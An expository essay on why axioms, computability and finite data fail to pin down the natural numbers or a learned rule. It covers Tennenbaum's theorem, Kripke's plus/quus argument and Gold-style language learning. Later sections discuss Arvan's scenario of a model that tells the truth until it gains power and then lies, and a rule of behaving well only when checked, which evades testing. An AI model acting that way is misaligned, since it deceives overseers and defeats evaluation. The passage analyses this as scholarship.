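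Defenders of this view can also use Lewis's reply to Putnam. If "all sets" really ranges over all sets, a Henkin model with sets missing is a misinterpretation, whether or not anyone can convince a sceptic of it. Stewart Shapiro gives a positive reason to believe that it does. Mathematicians seem to have a single natural number structure in mind, and first-order logic cannot explain how, so he argues that the best explanation is that they understand something stronger. This is a fair argument for someone who already believes the structure is unique, but it assumes what it would need to prove to a doubter.

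The sceptic also has trouble stating the doubt. Suppose everything we say about sets is about a countable model M, as the sceptic says it might be. Our word "countable" would then apply only to sets that are countable in M. M is not one of them, so "you are talking about a countable model" would be false in our language. Button and Walsh find versions of this argument in several philosophers, who take it from Putnam's own discussion of whether we might be brains in vats.

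We can also exclude c with less than full second-order logic, by adding to first-order logic the quantifier "there are finitely many" and an axiom that every number has finitely many numbers below it. A thoroughgoing sceptic can still dispute the meaning of "finitely many", but this makes the case for the natural numbers stronger than the case for the continuum. As Bays observed, the sceptic's own theorems use the notions of a finite formula and a finite proof. They do not need the notion of an arbitrary set of natural numbers, which the continuum hypothesis depends on.

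### What a machine could gain

A machine that derives sentences from axioms can use only rules of proof, and no such rules capture everything that follows from second-order axioms on the full reading. Dedekind's theorem helps explain why. His axioms have only one model up to isomorphism, so for every sentence of arithmetic, either it or its negation follows from them. If a program could list everything that follows, we could settle any question of arithmetic by waiting for the answer to appear, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules that out. In an online exchange quoted in *second-order logic is a myth* (Simpson, 1999), Robert Black concluded that second-order logic is no model of reasoning, because premises can entail a conclusion when we have no way to discover that they do.

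Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed what this means for AI in two posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), he imagines someone explaining numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The logician keeps finding unintended structures that fit the explanation, such as two numbers that are each other's successors, or a second chain that runs forever in both directions. They can rule out the second chain only by adopting induction over all properties, because some property holds along the chain from 0 and fails along the other. Yudkowsky concludes that we use axioms to specify which things we are talking about, and that these axioms specify the numbers uniquely.

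In the second post, *Second-Order Logic* (2013), one speaker argues the other side, pointing out that the standard rules for second-order logic prove exactly the same things as a first-order theory with two sorts of object (numbers and collections of numbers) and suitable axioms about the collections. A machine that follows the rules therefore behaves the same way whether we give its "all sets" the full interpretation or Henkin's.

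The other speaker looks for some benefit to an AI that reasons about the physical world, and suggests two:

- *A simpler hypothesis.* A learner that notices induction working for one property after another could adopt a single axiom that explains all the cases. With first-order axioms, it would need separate evidence for each of infinitely many. His opponent replies that we could build a learner that can adopt an infinite family of axioms at once, if a rule generates them.
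- *More predictions.* Imagine a machine that searches for a contradiction in first-order Peano arithmetic. The first-order axioms don't tell us that it will run forever, and the second-order ones do. But first-order set theory also proves this, and it proves more about numbers than second-order arithmetic does.

A third benefit, which does not come up in the dialogue, is that some theorems have enormously shorter proofs in a higher-order system, as Gödel announced in 1936. All three benefits come from the symbols and rules, so a machine would have them even if Henkin's reading were correct.

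Yudkowsky's speaker then argues from his own expectations that he has the standard numbers in mind. Whenever he comes to trust a stronger theory, he expects physical time to exclude whatever nonstandard moments that theory rules out. He takes this to mean that he believed in a smallest set of times all along, rather than relying on any particular theory. His opponent asks how to build an AI that reasons this way, and he admits that he doesn't know. The opponent suspects that the result would look like an AI that believes it lives inside a model of first-order set theory. By the end of the dialogue, neither speaker has identified anything that an AI with the full concept would do that an AI with the first-order theory would not.

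Several commenters argued that we can inspect proof systems but not models. One said that since programmers can encode either logic in the other, deciding which one a machine "really" uses might take hair-splitting. Another replied that encodings do not preserve everything. In first-order logic, statements that share no predicates are independent of one another, but once we encode sets as objects, almost every statement uses the same membership predicate. A commenter who said he specialised in logic thought the dispute was a pseudo-problem until somebody finds new axioms or a stronger proof system that decides the continuum hypothesis. Others asked how the speaker could know that physical space has no points hidden in its cracks, or that a machine will never halt when nobody can watch it forever.

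In *Accounting for Numbers*, a reply to the first post, the economist Steven Landsburg objected that with second-order axioms we have to know what the sentences mean before we can tell what follows from them, so we cannot get the meaning of "number" from the consequences. In his view, Yudkowsky had explained numbers in terms of sets, which still need explaining. The objection seems right about the full reading, because the logician in the first post can use the induction axiom to exclude the second chain only if he already understands "all properties".

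### Induction for any vocabulary

Vann McGee, Charles Parsons and Shaughan Lavine have tried to get the benefit of Dedekind's theorem without assuming that anyone grasps "all sets". In their view, someone who learns induction commits to it for any predicate they can express now or will be able to express after adding to their language, rather than only for a fixed list of formulas.

Parsons imagines two people, Kurt and Michael, who have each learned arithmetic and want to know whether they mean the same thing by "number". Each learns the other's words. Kurt can then apply his induction rule to predicates that contain Michael's vocabulary, such as "has exactly one partner among Michael's numbers", and Michael can do the same with Kurt's. This lets them use Dedekind's proof to conclude that their numbers are isomorphic.

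Someone who makes this kind of commitment also cannot consistently claim to have a number beyond those we reach from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. Suppose Michael introduces the word "ordinary" for 0 and the numbers we reach this way, and grants that the successor of an ordinary number is always ordinary. If he then claims that one of his own numbers is not ordinary, he contradicts the induction rule, which now applies to the new word.

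This is not enough to exclude c. After Kurt and Michael pool their words, their joint theory is still a first-order theory with an infinite model, so compactness applies to it. In some of its models, Kurt's numbers include nonstandard ones, Michael's include matching ones, and "ordinary" applies to them all. McGee and Parsons can answer that the commitment covers every possible extension of the language, including one with a predicate true of exactly the numbers we intended. That would exclude c, but only if such a predicate is possible, and the sceptic will ask what could give it that meaning. Button and Walsh observe that the open-ended rule, if read as holding for every subset of the domain, is only the second-order axiom in another notation. They also cite Hartry Field's doubt about whether Kurt is justified in assuming that Michael's induction rule covers the words Kurt introduces.

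### Internal categoricity

Dedekind's theorem is usually a statement in set theory about axioms and the structures that satisfy them. We can also write it as a single sentence of second-order logic. Let PA(N, 0, S) abbreviate the statement that the objects with property N, starting from 0 and ordered by S, obey the second-order Peano axioms. The sentence is then:

∀N₁ 0₁ S₁ N₂ 0₂ S₂ [(PA(N₁, 0₁, S₁) ∧ PA(N₂, 0₂, S₂)) → there is an isomorphism between them]

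This sentence does not mention axioms, truth or models. We can prove it with the ordinary rules of second-order logic, as Parsons saw and as Väänänen and Tong Wang showed in 2015. Logicians call this result internal categoricity. The proof follows Dedekind's. A formula defines the relation R, so the comprehension axioms guarantee that R exists, and the induction axiom lets us prove that R is an isomorphism. *Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) emphasises that the proof does not require us to say what "all sets" ranges over. Because the sentence is provable, it is true in every Henkin model, so any two number structures within the same Henkin model are isomorphic there. Dedekind's theorem follows, since full models are a special case of Henkin models.

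The result does not extend from one Henkin model to another. *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020) explains that each collection of sets gives a unique structure for the numbers, but different collections can give structures that are not isomorphic. In the Henkin model that contains c, every structure that obeys the axioms has its own counterpart of c. Button and Walsh therefore deny that internal categoricity can help explain how mathematical language gets its meaning, or defeat a sceptic about it. They think it is valuable because it shows that different speakers share a practice.

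For example, suppose Kurt holds that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from the second-order Peano axioms, and Michael holds that some number does. If the axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem each position is consistent too. But once they share a vocabulary, Kurt and Michael can prove that any arithmetical sentence is true of Kurt's numbers if and only if it is true of Michael's. Their views therefore contradict each other, and they cannot resolve the disagreement by saying that they are talking about different numbers. The proof doesn't show who is mistaken, and it relies on each accepting that the other's numbers obey induction for the shared vocabulary.

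We can get similar results without second-order logic. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen 2022) describes a version for arithmetic that starts from first-order assumptions. For set theory, *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* discusses a version by Väänänen with two membership symbols, one for each speaker, in which the axioms for each symbol may also use the other. The result depends on this sharing. Gödel's model, in which the continuum hypothesis is true, and Cohen's, in which it is false, each satisfy the axioms separately, but no model of the joint theory combines a universe where the hypothesis is true with one where it is false. Two set theorists who accept the joint axioms must therefore give the same answer about the continuum hypothesis, even though neither can prove what it is.

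## The view that computation singles out the natural numbers

Second-order axioms and open-ended induction look for the missing constraint in what people say about numbers. We can also look for it in what people do with them, such as adding. In 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum announced a theorem that connects adding with unintended models: no countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition, and none has computable multiplication. (An operation is computable if some program works out the answer for every input and always stops.)

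### A model with no method for adding

A program works on symbols, but a model's elements could be anything, so we have to say what it means to compute with them. If the model is countable, we can list its elements and use each element's position as its code. The codes need not follow the model's own order, so its zero might have the code 17. Addition in the model is computable if, for some such list, a program can take the codes of any two elements and return the code of their sum.

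In a countable nonstandard model, the copies of the integers that follow the ordinary numbers are ordered like the fractions, so we can label each nonstandard number with a fraction for its copy and an integer for its place in that copy. A program can then use the labels to compare numbers and find successors. But it can't work out from them which copy contains the sum of two nonstandard numbers, and by Tennenbaum's theorem no other labelling would let a program find the sums either.

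A proof along the lines of Smith's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2014) has three stages. The first stage defines two sets of numbers that no program can separate. Number all the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and run each one on its own number. Let A be the set of numbers whose programs stop with output 0, and B the set of those whose programs stop with output 1. Many numbers are in neither set, because their programs run forever or give some other output.

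Suppose a program D always stops, and outputs 1 for every member of A, 0 for every member of B, and either 0 or 1 for every other number. Aaronson calls this task consistent guessing. Let d be D's own number. If D outputs 1 on d, then d is in B, so D should have output 0. If D outputs 0 on d, then d is in A, so D should have output 1. Therefore no such program exists.

In the second stage, we store a set that separates A from B inside a single nonstandard number. We number the primes from 0, so 2 is prime 0, 3 is prime 1, 5 is prime 2 and 7 is prime 3. Suppose that, of the programs numbered below 4, only programs 1 and 3 stop with the output 0 within four steps. We record this with the number 3 × 7 = 21, because only prime 1 and prime 3 of the first four primes divide it. Peano arithmetic proves that such a number exists for every bound, so one also exists for every bound in any nonstandard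 model M. If we take a nonstandard number b in M as the bound, M contains a number c such that, for every n below b, prime n divides c exactly when, in M, program n stops with the output 0 within b steps.

Every ordinary number is below b, so c has a record for every actual program. Let X be the set of ordinary numbers n for which the nth prime divides c. All of A is in X, because a program that stops after, say, 5,000 steps also does so in M, and 5,000 is below b. Nothing in B is in X, because if program n stops with the output 1, it also does so in M, and Peano arithmetic proves that no program stops with two different outputs. So X separates A from B, and by the first stage no program can decide which numbers are in X.

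(X can also contain the numbers of programs that never stop, if in M they "stop" after a nonstandard number of steps. As Smith explains, this is why the theorem does not follow directly from the halting problem, the fact that no program can tell which programs stop.)

For the last stage, suppose that addition in M were computable. We could then find out whether a number n is in X by dividing c by prime n. Take n = 1, so that the prime is 3. Peano arithmetic proves that every number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when we divide it by 3, so M contains some q for which one of these equations is true:

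c = q + q + q

c = q + q + q + 1

c = q + q + q + 1 + 1

We go through the elements of M in the order of their codes and use the addition program to check the three equations for each. Since q has some code, we reach it eventually. If the first equation is true, 3 divides c and 1 is in X; otherwise one of the other two is true and 1 is not in X. The same search works for every n, with more equations for larger primes, so a program with the code of c written into it could decide X. But no program can decide X, so addition in M is not computable. A similar argument shows that multiplication is not computable.

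### What the theorem depends on

The theorem needs some induction. The stray objects p and q satisfied the equations for addition and were easy to add. The Open Logic Project gives a similar example for the weak theory Q, which has no induction axioms. The model contains the ordinary numbers and one extra object that is its own successor. If we give the extra object the code 0 and each ordinary number n the code n + 1, the sum of codes x and y is x + y − 1, or 0 if either of them is 0.

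According to *Diophantine problems*, John Shepherdson found computable nonstandard models of a theory that has induction only for formulas without "all" or "some", so the theorem does not extend to that theory. It does apply once we add induction for formulas that say some number below a given bound has a property.

Whether computability rules out nonstandard models also depends on which operations we treat as basic. We can rewrite Peano arithmetic as a theory of finite sets by letting each number stand for the set of places where its binary form has a 1. In binary, 5 is 101, so it stands for the set containing 0 and 2. The nonstandard models of this theory are not computable either. But *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem* (Pakhomov 2022) constructs another version of Peano arithmetic whose only basic symbol is S, a relation between three objects. In this version, x is a member of y exactly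 when S(x, y, z) is true for every z. We can define S in terms of addition and multiplication, and vice versa, so the two theories differ only in which notions they start from. Yet the new theory has a nonstandard model in which a program can decide S. Recovering membership from S would require checking infinitely many objects z, so a program that decides S doesn't give us a way to compute addition.

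*Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (Maia, 2026) extended the result to stronger theories. If we set any fixed limit on how often a sentence alternates between "all" and "some", and add to Peano's axioms every true sentence of arithmetic within that limit, a suitable choice of basic symbols still allows a computable nonstandard model. Pakhomov had already proved that no choice of symbols allows one if we add every true sentence. With Peano's axioms alone, anyone who argues from Tennenbaum's theorem therefore has to explain why addition must be computable and why a computable S isn't enough.

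### From adding to the numbers

Halbach and Horsten (2005), in *Computational Structuralism*, answer that numbers are things we calculate with. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1965 that it should be possible to work out which of two numbers is greater. Halbach and Horsten extend this to sums and products, because "if we cannot calculate with objects, then they are not numbers".

Suppose a woman accepts the Peano axioms and has a method for adding any two numbers. According to Church's thesis, which is widely accepted, a program can carry out any method that a person could follow step by step. Addition as she understands it is therefore computable, and by Tennenbaum's theorem her numbers are isomorphic to the ordinary ones. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) call her knowledge that the axioms are true "know-that" and her ability to add "know-how".

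This account requires less of her than second-order logic does. She doesn't need the idea of a set of numbers, or even the word "finite", although anyone who describes her situation needs both. Halbach and Horsten also think the collection of all sets of natural numbers is a much more doubtful notion than the numbers themselves, because of Gödel's and Cohen's results on the continuum hypothesis.

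However, people can only calculate with objects of a suitable kind. Horsten gives an example in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* (2012) of a model in which 0 is a star, 1 is some mud, and the other numbers are arbitrary physical objects such as a shoe and a cat's hair. The model is isomorphic to the natural numbers, but nobody could add in it. Giving every object a symbol and calculating with the symbols would solve this only if we knew that no object lacked a symbol, and if we could know that, we could have excluded nonstandard numbers without the theorem. Halbach and Horsten conclude that the intended models of arithmetic are themselves systems of symbols, such as Roman or Arabic numerals.

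The argument is about people, but it should also apply to a machine that can add and has induction axioms. A pocket calculator can add but has no induction axioms, and without these a model of arithmetic can contain objects other than the natural numbers and still have computable addition. A program that adds numerals and derives theorems from the Peano axioms would qualify, provided there is a fact about which function a physical machine computes, which some philosophers doubt.

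### What "computable" takes for granted

A program computes a function only if it stops after finitely many steps on every input. In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2012), Button and Smith object that "finitely many" is the notion a sceptic about numbers asks us to explain. They compare the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem with one based on a much easier theorem, that a model of Peano arithmetic is isomorphic to the ordinary numbers if each of its elements has only finitely many below it. According to this second argument, children who learn to count backwards can see on reflection that every number has finitely many predecessors, so they must mean the ordinary numbers. A sceptic would not accept this, because it assumes that "finitely many" already has a definite meaning. Button and Smith think the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem makes the same assumption when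 it uses the word "computable".

The circularity can be seen in a nonstandard model M of Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves that the school method of addition always stops, so this is also true in M. When the method adds a nonstandard number c to itself in M, it processes numerals with a nonstandard number of digits and "stops" after a nonstandard number of steps. If someone's word "finite" covered all the elements of M, they could correctly say that they have a method for adding any two numbers that always stops after finitely many steps.

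Halbach and Horsten expected a version of this objection. They reply that they mean "computable" in the practical sense of what people can do with symbols, a sense that comes before any mathematical definition. But in practice people can only add fairly small numbers. Button and Smith point out that to cover larger numbers, we have to talk about what people could do in principle, given any finite amount of time.

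In a 2002 talk, the philosopher Walter Dean explored the argument that Tennenbaum's theorem fixes what "number" means, but he later rejected it. In *Models and Computability* (2014), he argues that the theorem instead suggests that some of our words for computation are themselves relative to a model.

Button and Smith note that someone could mean the numbers in a suitable nonstandard model and still agree with everyone else about every sum and every theorem, so the dispute is not about whether people might start adding wrongly.

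Horsten replies that he is assuming people do mean the ordinary numbers and asking how this came about, not trying to convince a sceptic. In his account, a child learns a routine for adding, and she need not know that it always stops or have any concept of finiteness. The world ensures that it stops after finitely many steps. What she means depends on the routine itself and not on a theory about it, so reinterpreting the theory, as a sceptic could, wouldn't change what she means. Lewis gave Putnam the same kind of answer about causes.

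Øystein Linnebo objected to Horsten in conversation that if an ability can fix a meaning, the ability to count seems to be enough. We can in principle count up to any ordinary number, but nobody could ever count up to c if each step takes some minimum time. Horsten answers that counting shows that the things the child reaches are numbers, but not that there are no others. Her teacher could tell her that there are no others, but she would already need the concept of a natural number to understand this fully. Horsten thinks addition is different because the child learns what to do with any two numbers, and she would not have mastered the method if it failed for some of them.

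This difference is hard to accept because "any two numbers" is as general as "all the numbers". If a child can learn the first without already knowing what it covers, she can presumably learn the second in the same way. A defender who relies on practice could therefore appeal to counting without using Tennenbaum's theorem. The argument does show that someone has to grant very little to exclude c. Anyone who thinks there is always a fact about whether a program eventually stops already relies on a definite notion of "finitely many steps", and this notion is enough.

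### Why the argument does not reach the continuum

Halbach and Horsten admit they have little to say about how we fix the real numbers. Horsten calls this "a wholly different matter" and thinks the explanation may have to involve second-order logic or set theory.

Their requirement gives the wrong answer when applied to the real numbers. A program works on finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of these, so no notation can name every real number. But we can name every real algebraic number by giving a polynomial with integer coefficients and two fractions with exactly one of its roots between them. For example, √2 is the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2. Standard algorithms can add, multiply and compare numbers in this form. The real algebraic numbers also satisfy all the first-order truths about +, × and < of the real numbers, so requiring a computable model would exclude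 the real numbers and accept a structure without π.

Computability cannot distinguish an intended model of ZFC set theory from an unintended one, because no model of ZFC is computable. Godziszewski and Hamkins prove this in *Computable Quotient Presentations of Models of Arithmetic and Set Theory*, and their result holds even if several codes can represent the same set.

### The real numbers that a program can give

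A program can still give us individual real numbers to any precision we ask for. Alan Turing introduced the idea in 1936. In a common modern version, a real number x is computable if some program takes any natural number n and returns a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of x. For π, a program can use the series

π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

The error is always smaller than the first term left out, so the program adds terms until the next one is small enough. This method works for any precision, but it is very slow, and much faster methods exist. Programs can also combine computable numbers. To find x + y to within 1/1,000, a program can add approximations of x and y that are each accurate to within 1/2,000.

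The real numbers that people usually name, such as √2 and π, are all computable. But there are only countably many programs, so only countably many real numbers are computable, and most are not. No program can list a program for every computable number and nothing else, because we could then apply Cantor's diagonal argument to the list and compute a number it had missed. A list of all the computable numbers does exist, like the missing pairing in Skolem's paradox, but no program produces it.

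We also cannot always tell whether two computable numbers are equal. Take any program P. Let x be 1/2ᵏ if P stops at step k, and 0 if P never stops. We can compute x to within 1/2ⁿ by running P for n steps. If it has stopped at some step k, we return 1/2ᵏ, and otherwise we return 0. So x is a computable number. If we could always decide whether such a number equals 0, we could decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. Computing two numbers to greater and greater precision will eventually reveal a difference if there is one, but it can never confirm that they are equal.

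The computable numbers also have gaps. In 1949 Ernst Specker described an increasing, bounded list of fractions that a program can produce but whose limit is not computable. We can construct one by running all the programs side by side and adding 1/2ⁿ to a running total whenever program n stops. The total never exceeds 2, so it approaches a real number s. If we could compute s, we could wait until the total was less than 1/2ⁿ below it. If program n had not stopped by then, it never would, because stopping would push the total past s. We could therefore again decide which programs stop. So the fractions on this list have computable upper bounds but no least computable upper bound, and the computable numbers do not satisfy the least-upper-bound axiom.

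## The view that finite training data leave the learned rule open

The argument from computation assumes there is a fact about which function a person or a machine computes. Saul Kripke challenged this assumption in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Kripke wrote about people, but his argument also applies to a network that learns to add from examples, because it has processed only finitely many sums.

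### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has added many pairs of numbers, but never a number as large as 57. We ask her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that whenever she used the word "plus" in the past, she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as addition. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Kripke accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

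She could reply that she was following a method of counting out a heap of marbles for each number, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. But she has counted only finitely many heaps too. Perhaps by "count" she meant a procedure that gives 5 whenever one of the combined heaps has 57 or more marbles. She could also say that x + S(y) = S(x + y) for all x and y. Quus breaks this equation, because 56 quus 56 is 112, so 56 quus 57 would have to be 113, but it is 5. The sceptic will then ask what made "all x and y" cover numbers above 56.

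A person who means quus disagrees with everyone else about ordinary sums as soon as a number reaches 57, whereas someone who means the numbers in a nonstandard model does not. Kripke's argument therefore bears directly on what a system does with new inputs. For any training set of sums, and any answer we choose for a sum outside it, some function agrees with all the examples and gives that answer.

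### Machines that break down

One reply is that her meaning depends on what she was disposed to say, including answers to questions nobody asked. If she would have answered 125, she meant addition. This reply seems even stronger for a trained network, because its weights determine an output for every input it accepts.

Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing them, and every calculator and network has a limit on the length of its input. A person's dispositions fit addition, but they also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for them to take in. Asking what the person would say with a larger brain and a longer life doesn't settle which rule they follow, because the answer depends on which rule the improved brain would follow.

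The second objection is that people and machines make mistakes. People forget to carry, wires melt and gears slip. If a machine computed whatever function matched its outputs, it could never malfunction. We normally call an output a malfunction because it differs from what the designer intended. But then the designer's intention determines the function, and the sceptic can ask what determines the intention.

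These objections separate the question of what a network will output from the question of what rule it is following. Suppose a network adds correctly up to twenty digits and gives wrong answers after that. Its weights already determine what it will output for any two thirty-digit numbers, and we can find out by running it. They do not determine whether it is adding badly or correctly computing some other function that matches addition up to twenty digits. Both descriptions fit every output. An engineer can predict the network's outputs without choosing between them, but anyone who calls an output an error has chosen the first.

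Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training data in place of the woman's past answers. They consider the reply that training gives a network something like a disposition, which is a probability for each word in each type of context. They answer that nothing justifies assuming that new contexts will follow the same distribution as the old ones. Kripke concluded that a community's practice of correction makes an answer right. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) infers from this that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following its rules.

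### Telling the truth until a certain date

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses an argument of this form against AI alignment, first in the journal *AI & Society* and then in a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He says a language model could have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie in pursuit of its own goals. All data from before that date fit both functions. Arvan argues that infinitely many misaligned functions fit the same tests as any well-behaved one, so no test can show that a system is aligned.

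He extends the argument to interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings to find out what it has learned. In his view, researchers have to interpret these workings through observations, which cover a tiny share of the situations the system could meet. He concludes that the only way we can manage AI systems is the way we manage people, with police, armies and social incentives.

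His date has now passed, but the argument works just as well with a later one. He also wrongly claims that the possible prompts are uncountable. Each prompt is a finite string, so there are only countably many, and a network with a maximum input length accepts only finitely many. Nobody could test them all, though, so the correction doesn't help the tester much.

A more serious objection is that the argument would also undermine predictions we reasonably rely on. Everything we have seen of gravity also fits the theory that gravity will stop next year, yet we still expect it to continue. Arvan's defenders can answer that we have good grounds to expect simple laws in nature but not in a trained network, since training can have complicated effects that no one intended. That may be true, but supporting it would take evidence about how training works, and the number of functions that fit the data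 isn't such evidence. Arvan's own remedy also depends on extrapolation, because a government that deters a system with penalties assumes that a system which has responded to penalties so far will continue to do so.

Engineers can also use formal verification, which proves that a circuit gives the right result for every input. Intel turned to it after a 1994 recall of a processor that made errors in division, which cost the company $475 million, because nobody could test every pair of numbers. A network's weights are as open to inspection as a circuit diagram, so the limits of testing don't rule out a similar proof for a network. But such a proof would need a formal definition of "tells the truth", which nobody has. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that the tasks people give to AI normally lack a formal definition.

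Arvan's case is stronger without the arbitrary date. He points out that language models can recognise when researchers are testing them. A rule such as "behave well when someone is checking" needs no date and fits every test the system can recognise as a test. Training could also reward it, because good behaviour earns the same score whatever produces it. So the worry about hidden misalignment is reasonable, but it depends on facts about particular systems and their training. The argument from infinitely many functions doesn't depend on those facts and would apply just as well to a thermostat.

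### Gold's theorem

Kripke and Arvan ask what one finite body of evidence can settle. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied an easier task, in which the evidence grows without limit and the learner only has to settle on the right rule eventually. In his setting, a language is any set of strings. A teacher chooses a language from a class known to the learner and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and with repetitions allowed, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

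Gold proved that if a class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one, no learner can identify every language in it. For example, if the strings are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, the infinite language could be the set of all of them.

1. Suppose some learner can identify every language in the class. The teacher presents 0 again and again. This is a legitimate presentation of the language {0}, so at some point the learner must guess {0}.
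2. The teacher then presents 1 again and again. Everything so far is a legitimate presentation of {0, 1}, so at some point the learner must guess {0, 1}.
3. The teacher continues with 2, then 3, and so on without end. Every numeral eventually appears, so this is a presentation of the infinite language. But the learner has guessed a finite language infinitely often, so it never settles on the infinite one.

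The proof assumes nothing about the learner's speed, memory or computing power. A learner that always guesses exactly what it has seen so far will identify every finite language but miss the infinite one, while a learner that always guesses "all the numerals" will identify only the infinite one. No learner can reliably identify both "all the numbers" and "all the numbers up to n" for each n from positive examples alone.

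Whether identification is possible depends on the class of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that, leaving aside limits on computing power, it is possible exactly when every language in the class has a tell-tale. A tell-tale is a finite set of the language's strings such that any other language in the class that contains the set also contains a string outside the original language. The set of all numerals has no tell-tale in Gold's class, because every finite set of numerals is itself a smaller language in the class. If we remove the finite languages and keep a single infinite one, identification becomes possible.

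The type of evidence matters too. If the teacher also presents strings outside the language and labels them as such, the learner can go through a countable list of candidates and always guess the first one that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate disagrees with the target about some string, and once that string appears, the learner drops the candidate for good. Gold's obstacle comes from a candidate that is too large, which positive examples can never refute. Language models first train on text that consists mostly of positive examples, but later training with human or automatic feedback also penalises wrong outputs.

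### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

A language model has to produce text, but it does not have to identify the language it has learned. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's setting but changes the learner's task. After each example, the learner must output a string it has not yet seen, and it succeeds if from some point on all its outputs belong to the target language. Every candidate language must be infinite, since otherwise the learner would run out of new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one learner succeeds for every countable list of candidates, including lists for which identification is impossible.

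The obvious method fails. If the learner works through the list and generates from the first candidate that fits the examples, it can get stuck on one that is too large. Suppose the list begins like this, and the target is the even numbers:

- L₁: all positive whole numbers
- L₂: the multiples of 3
- L₃: the even numbers
- L₄: the even numbers other than 10

The first example, say 2, eliminates L₂. Nothing will ever eliminate L₁, so the learner might output odd numbers forever.

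Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies within every earlier candidate that also fits them. L₁, L₃ and L₄ are all critical after the example 2. At step t, their learner finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs a new string from it. At step 4 it might use L₄, which is the wrong language, but all its members are even, so the output is valid. If the teacher later presents 10, L₄ no longer fits the examples.

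The general proof works the same way. Only finitely many candidates come before the target in the list. Each one that doesn't contain the whole target lacks some string of it, and stops fitting once the teacher presents that string. After some finite step, every earlier candidate that still fits contains the whole target, so the target is critical and stays critical. Any later critical candidate must lie within the target, because the target is an earlier candidate that fits. From then on, the learner always generates from the target or part of it. The learner never identifies the target's position in the list or detects that it has stopped making mistakes.

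The theorem depends on the list being countable. If every infinite set of strings is a candidate, the teacher can defeat any learner by always presenting a new string that the learner has not yet output, and taking the target to be exactly the strings presented. The learner then never generates a valid new string, because each of its outputs has either already been presented or is outside the target. Restricting the candidates to languages that some program can list is enough for the theorem to apply, because there are only countably many such languages.

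*GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) translates results from 30 papers on the subject into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and distinguishes three strengths of guarantee. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem, the number of examples needed can depend on both the target and the order of presentation. Under a stronger guarantee, it depends only on the target, and under the strongest, one number works for the whole class. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved the strongest for finite lists. By contrast, no fixed number of examples suffices for identification even if the only candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", because any number of even-length strings fits both. Li and Zhang also found and repaired a gap in one published proof. They list 14 of the 405 claims they catalogued as inconsistent or contradicted as currently stated, so some caution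 about this young literature is sensible.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 changes the assumptions. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) determines which infinite families of languages, whatever their size, allow generation. It also shows that if any learner succeeds for a family, so does one that ignores the order and repetition of the examples. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) considers learners that cannot store everything they have seen. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes the requirement that errors eventually stop and measures precision and recall instead.

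Much of the research concerns a limitation of the original method. To stay within the target language, the learner may generate from smaller and smaller parts of it, so its outputs can all be valid without representing the whole language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) showed that it is for a large family of generators. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) and *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) study how much of the target a generator can cover.

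This limits how far the theorem can reassure an operator who has told a system never to delete a backup. A system that generates in the limit could eventually produce only permitted actions by keeping to a narrow range of them, and might still be unable to judge whether an action someone else proposes is permitted. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that detecting invalid outputs from positive examples alone is as hard as Gold's identification problem, which is harder than generation. Detection becomes possible for every countable list once the detector also has examples labelled as wrong.

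### A claimed proof that language models cannot learn "every"

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that language models cannot learn the meaning of "every", or of related words such as "always" and "never", because of how these models assign probabilities. They imagine a robot instructed to tighten every screw of a door and never to walk on an aeroplane wing, where getting things mostly right is not good enough.

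Their test sentence is "Every object is blue". They describe a situation by a string with one entry for each object, such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is not blue, a₃ is blue". For strings of length n, the hypothesis h∀ is the set of strings in which every entry is "blue". They hold that a learner has the full meaning of "every" only if it learns the matching hypothesis for infinite strings. Knowing that objects 1 to n are all blue is not enough, because a larger domain could still contain an object that is not blue.

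They say that a network effectively learns a hypothesis h if, after finite training, there is a fixed number α such that

μ(s | h) > α > μ₀(s | h) exactly when s belongs to h.

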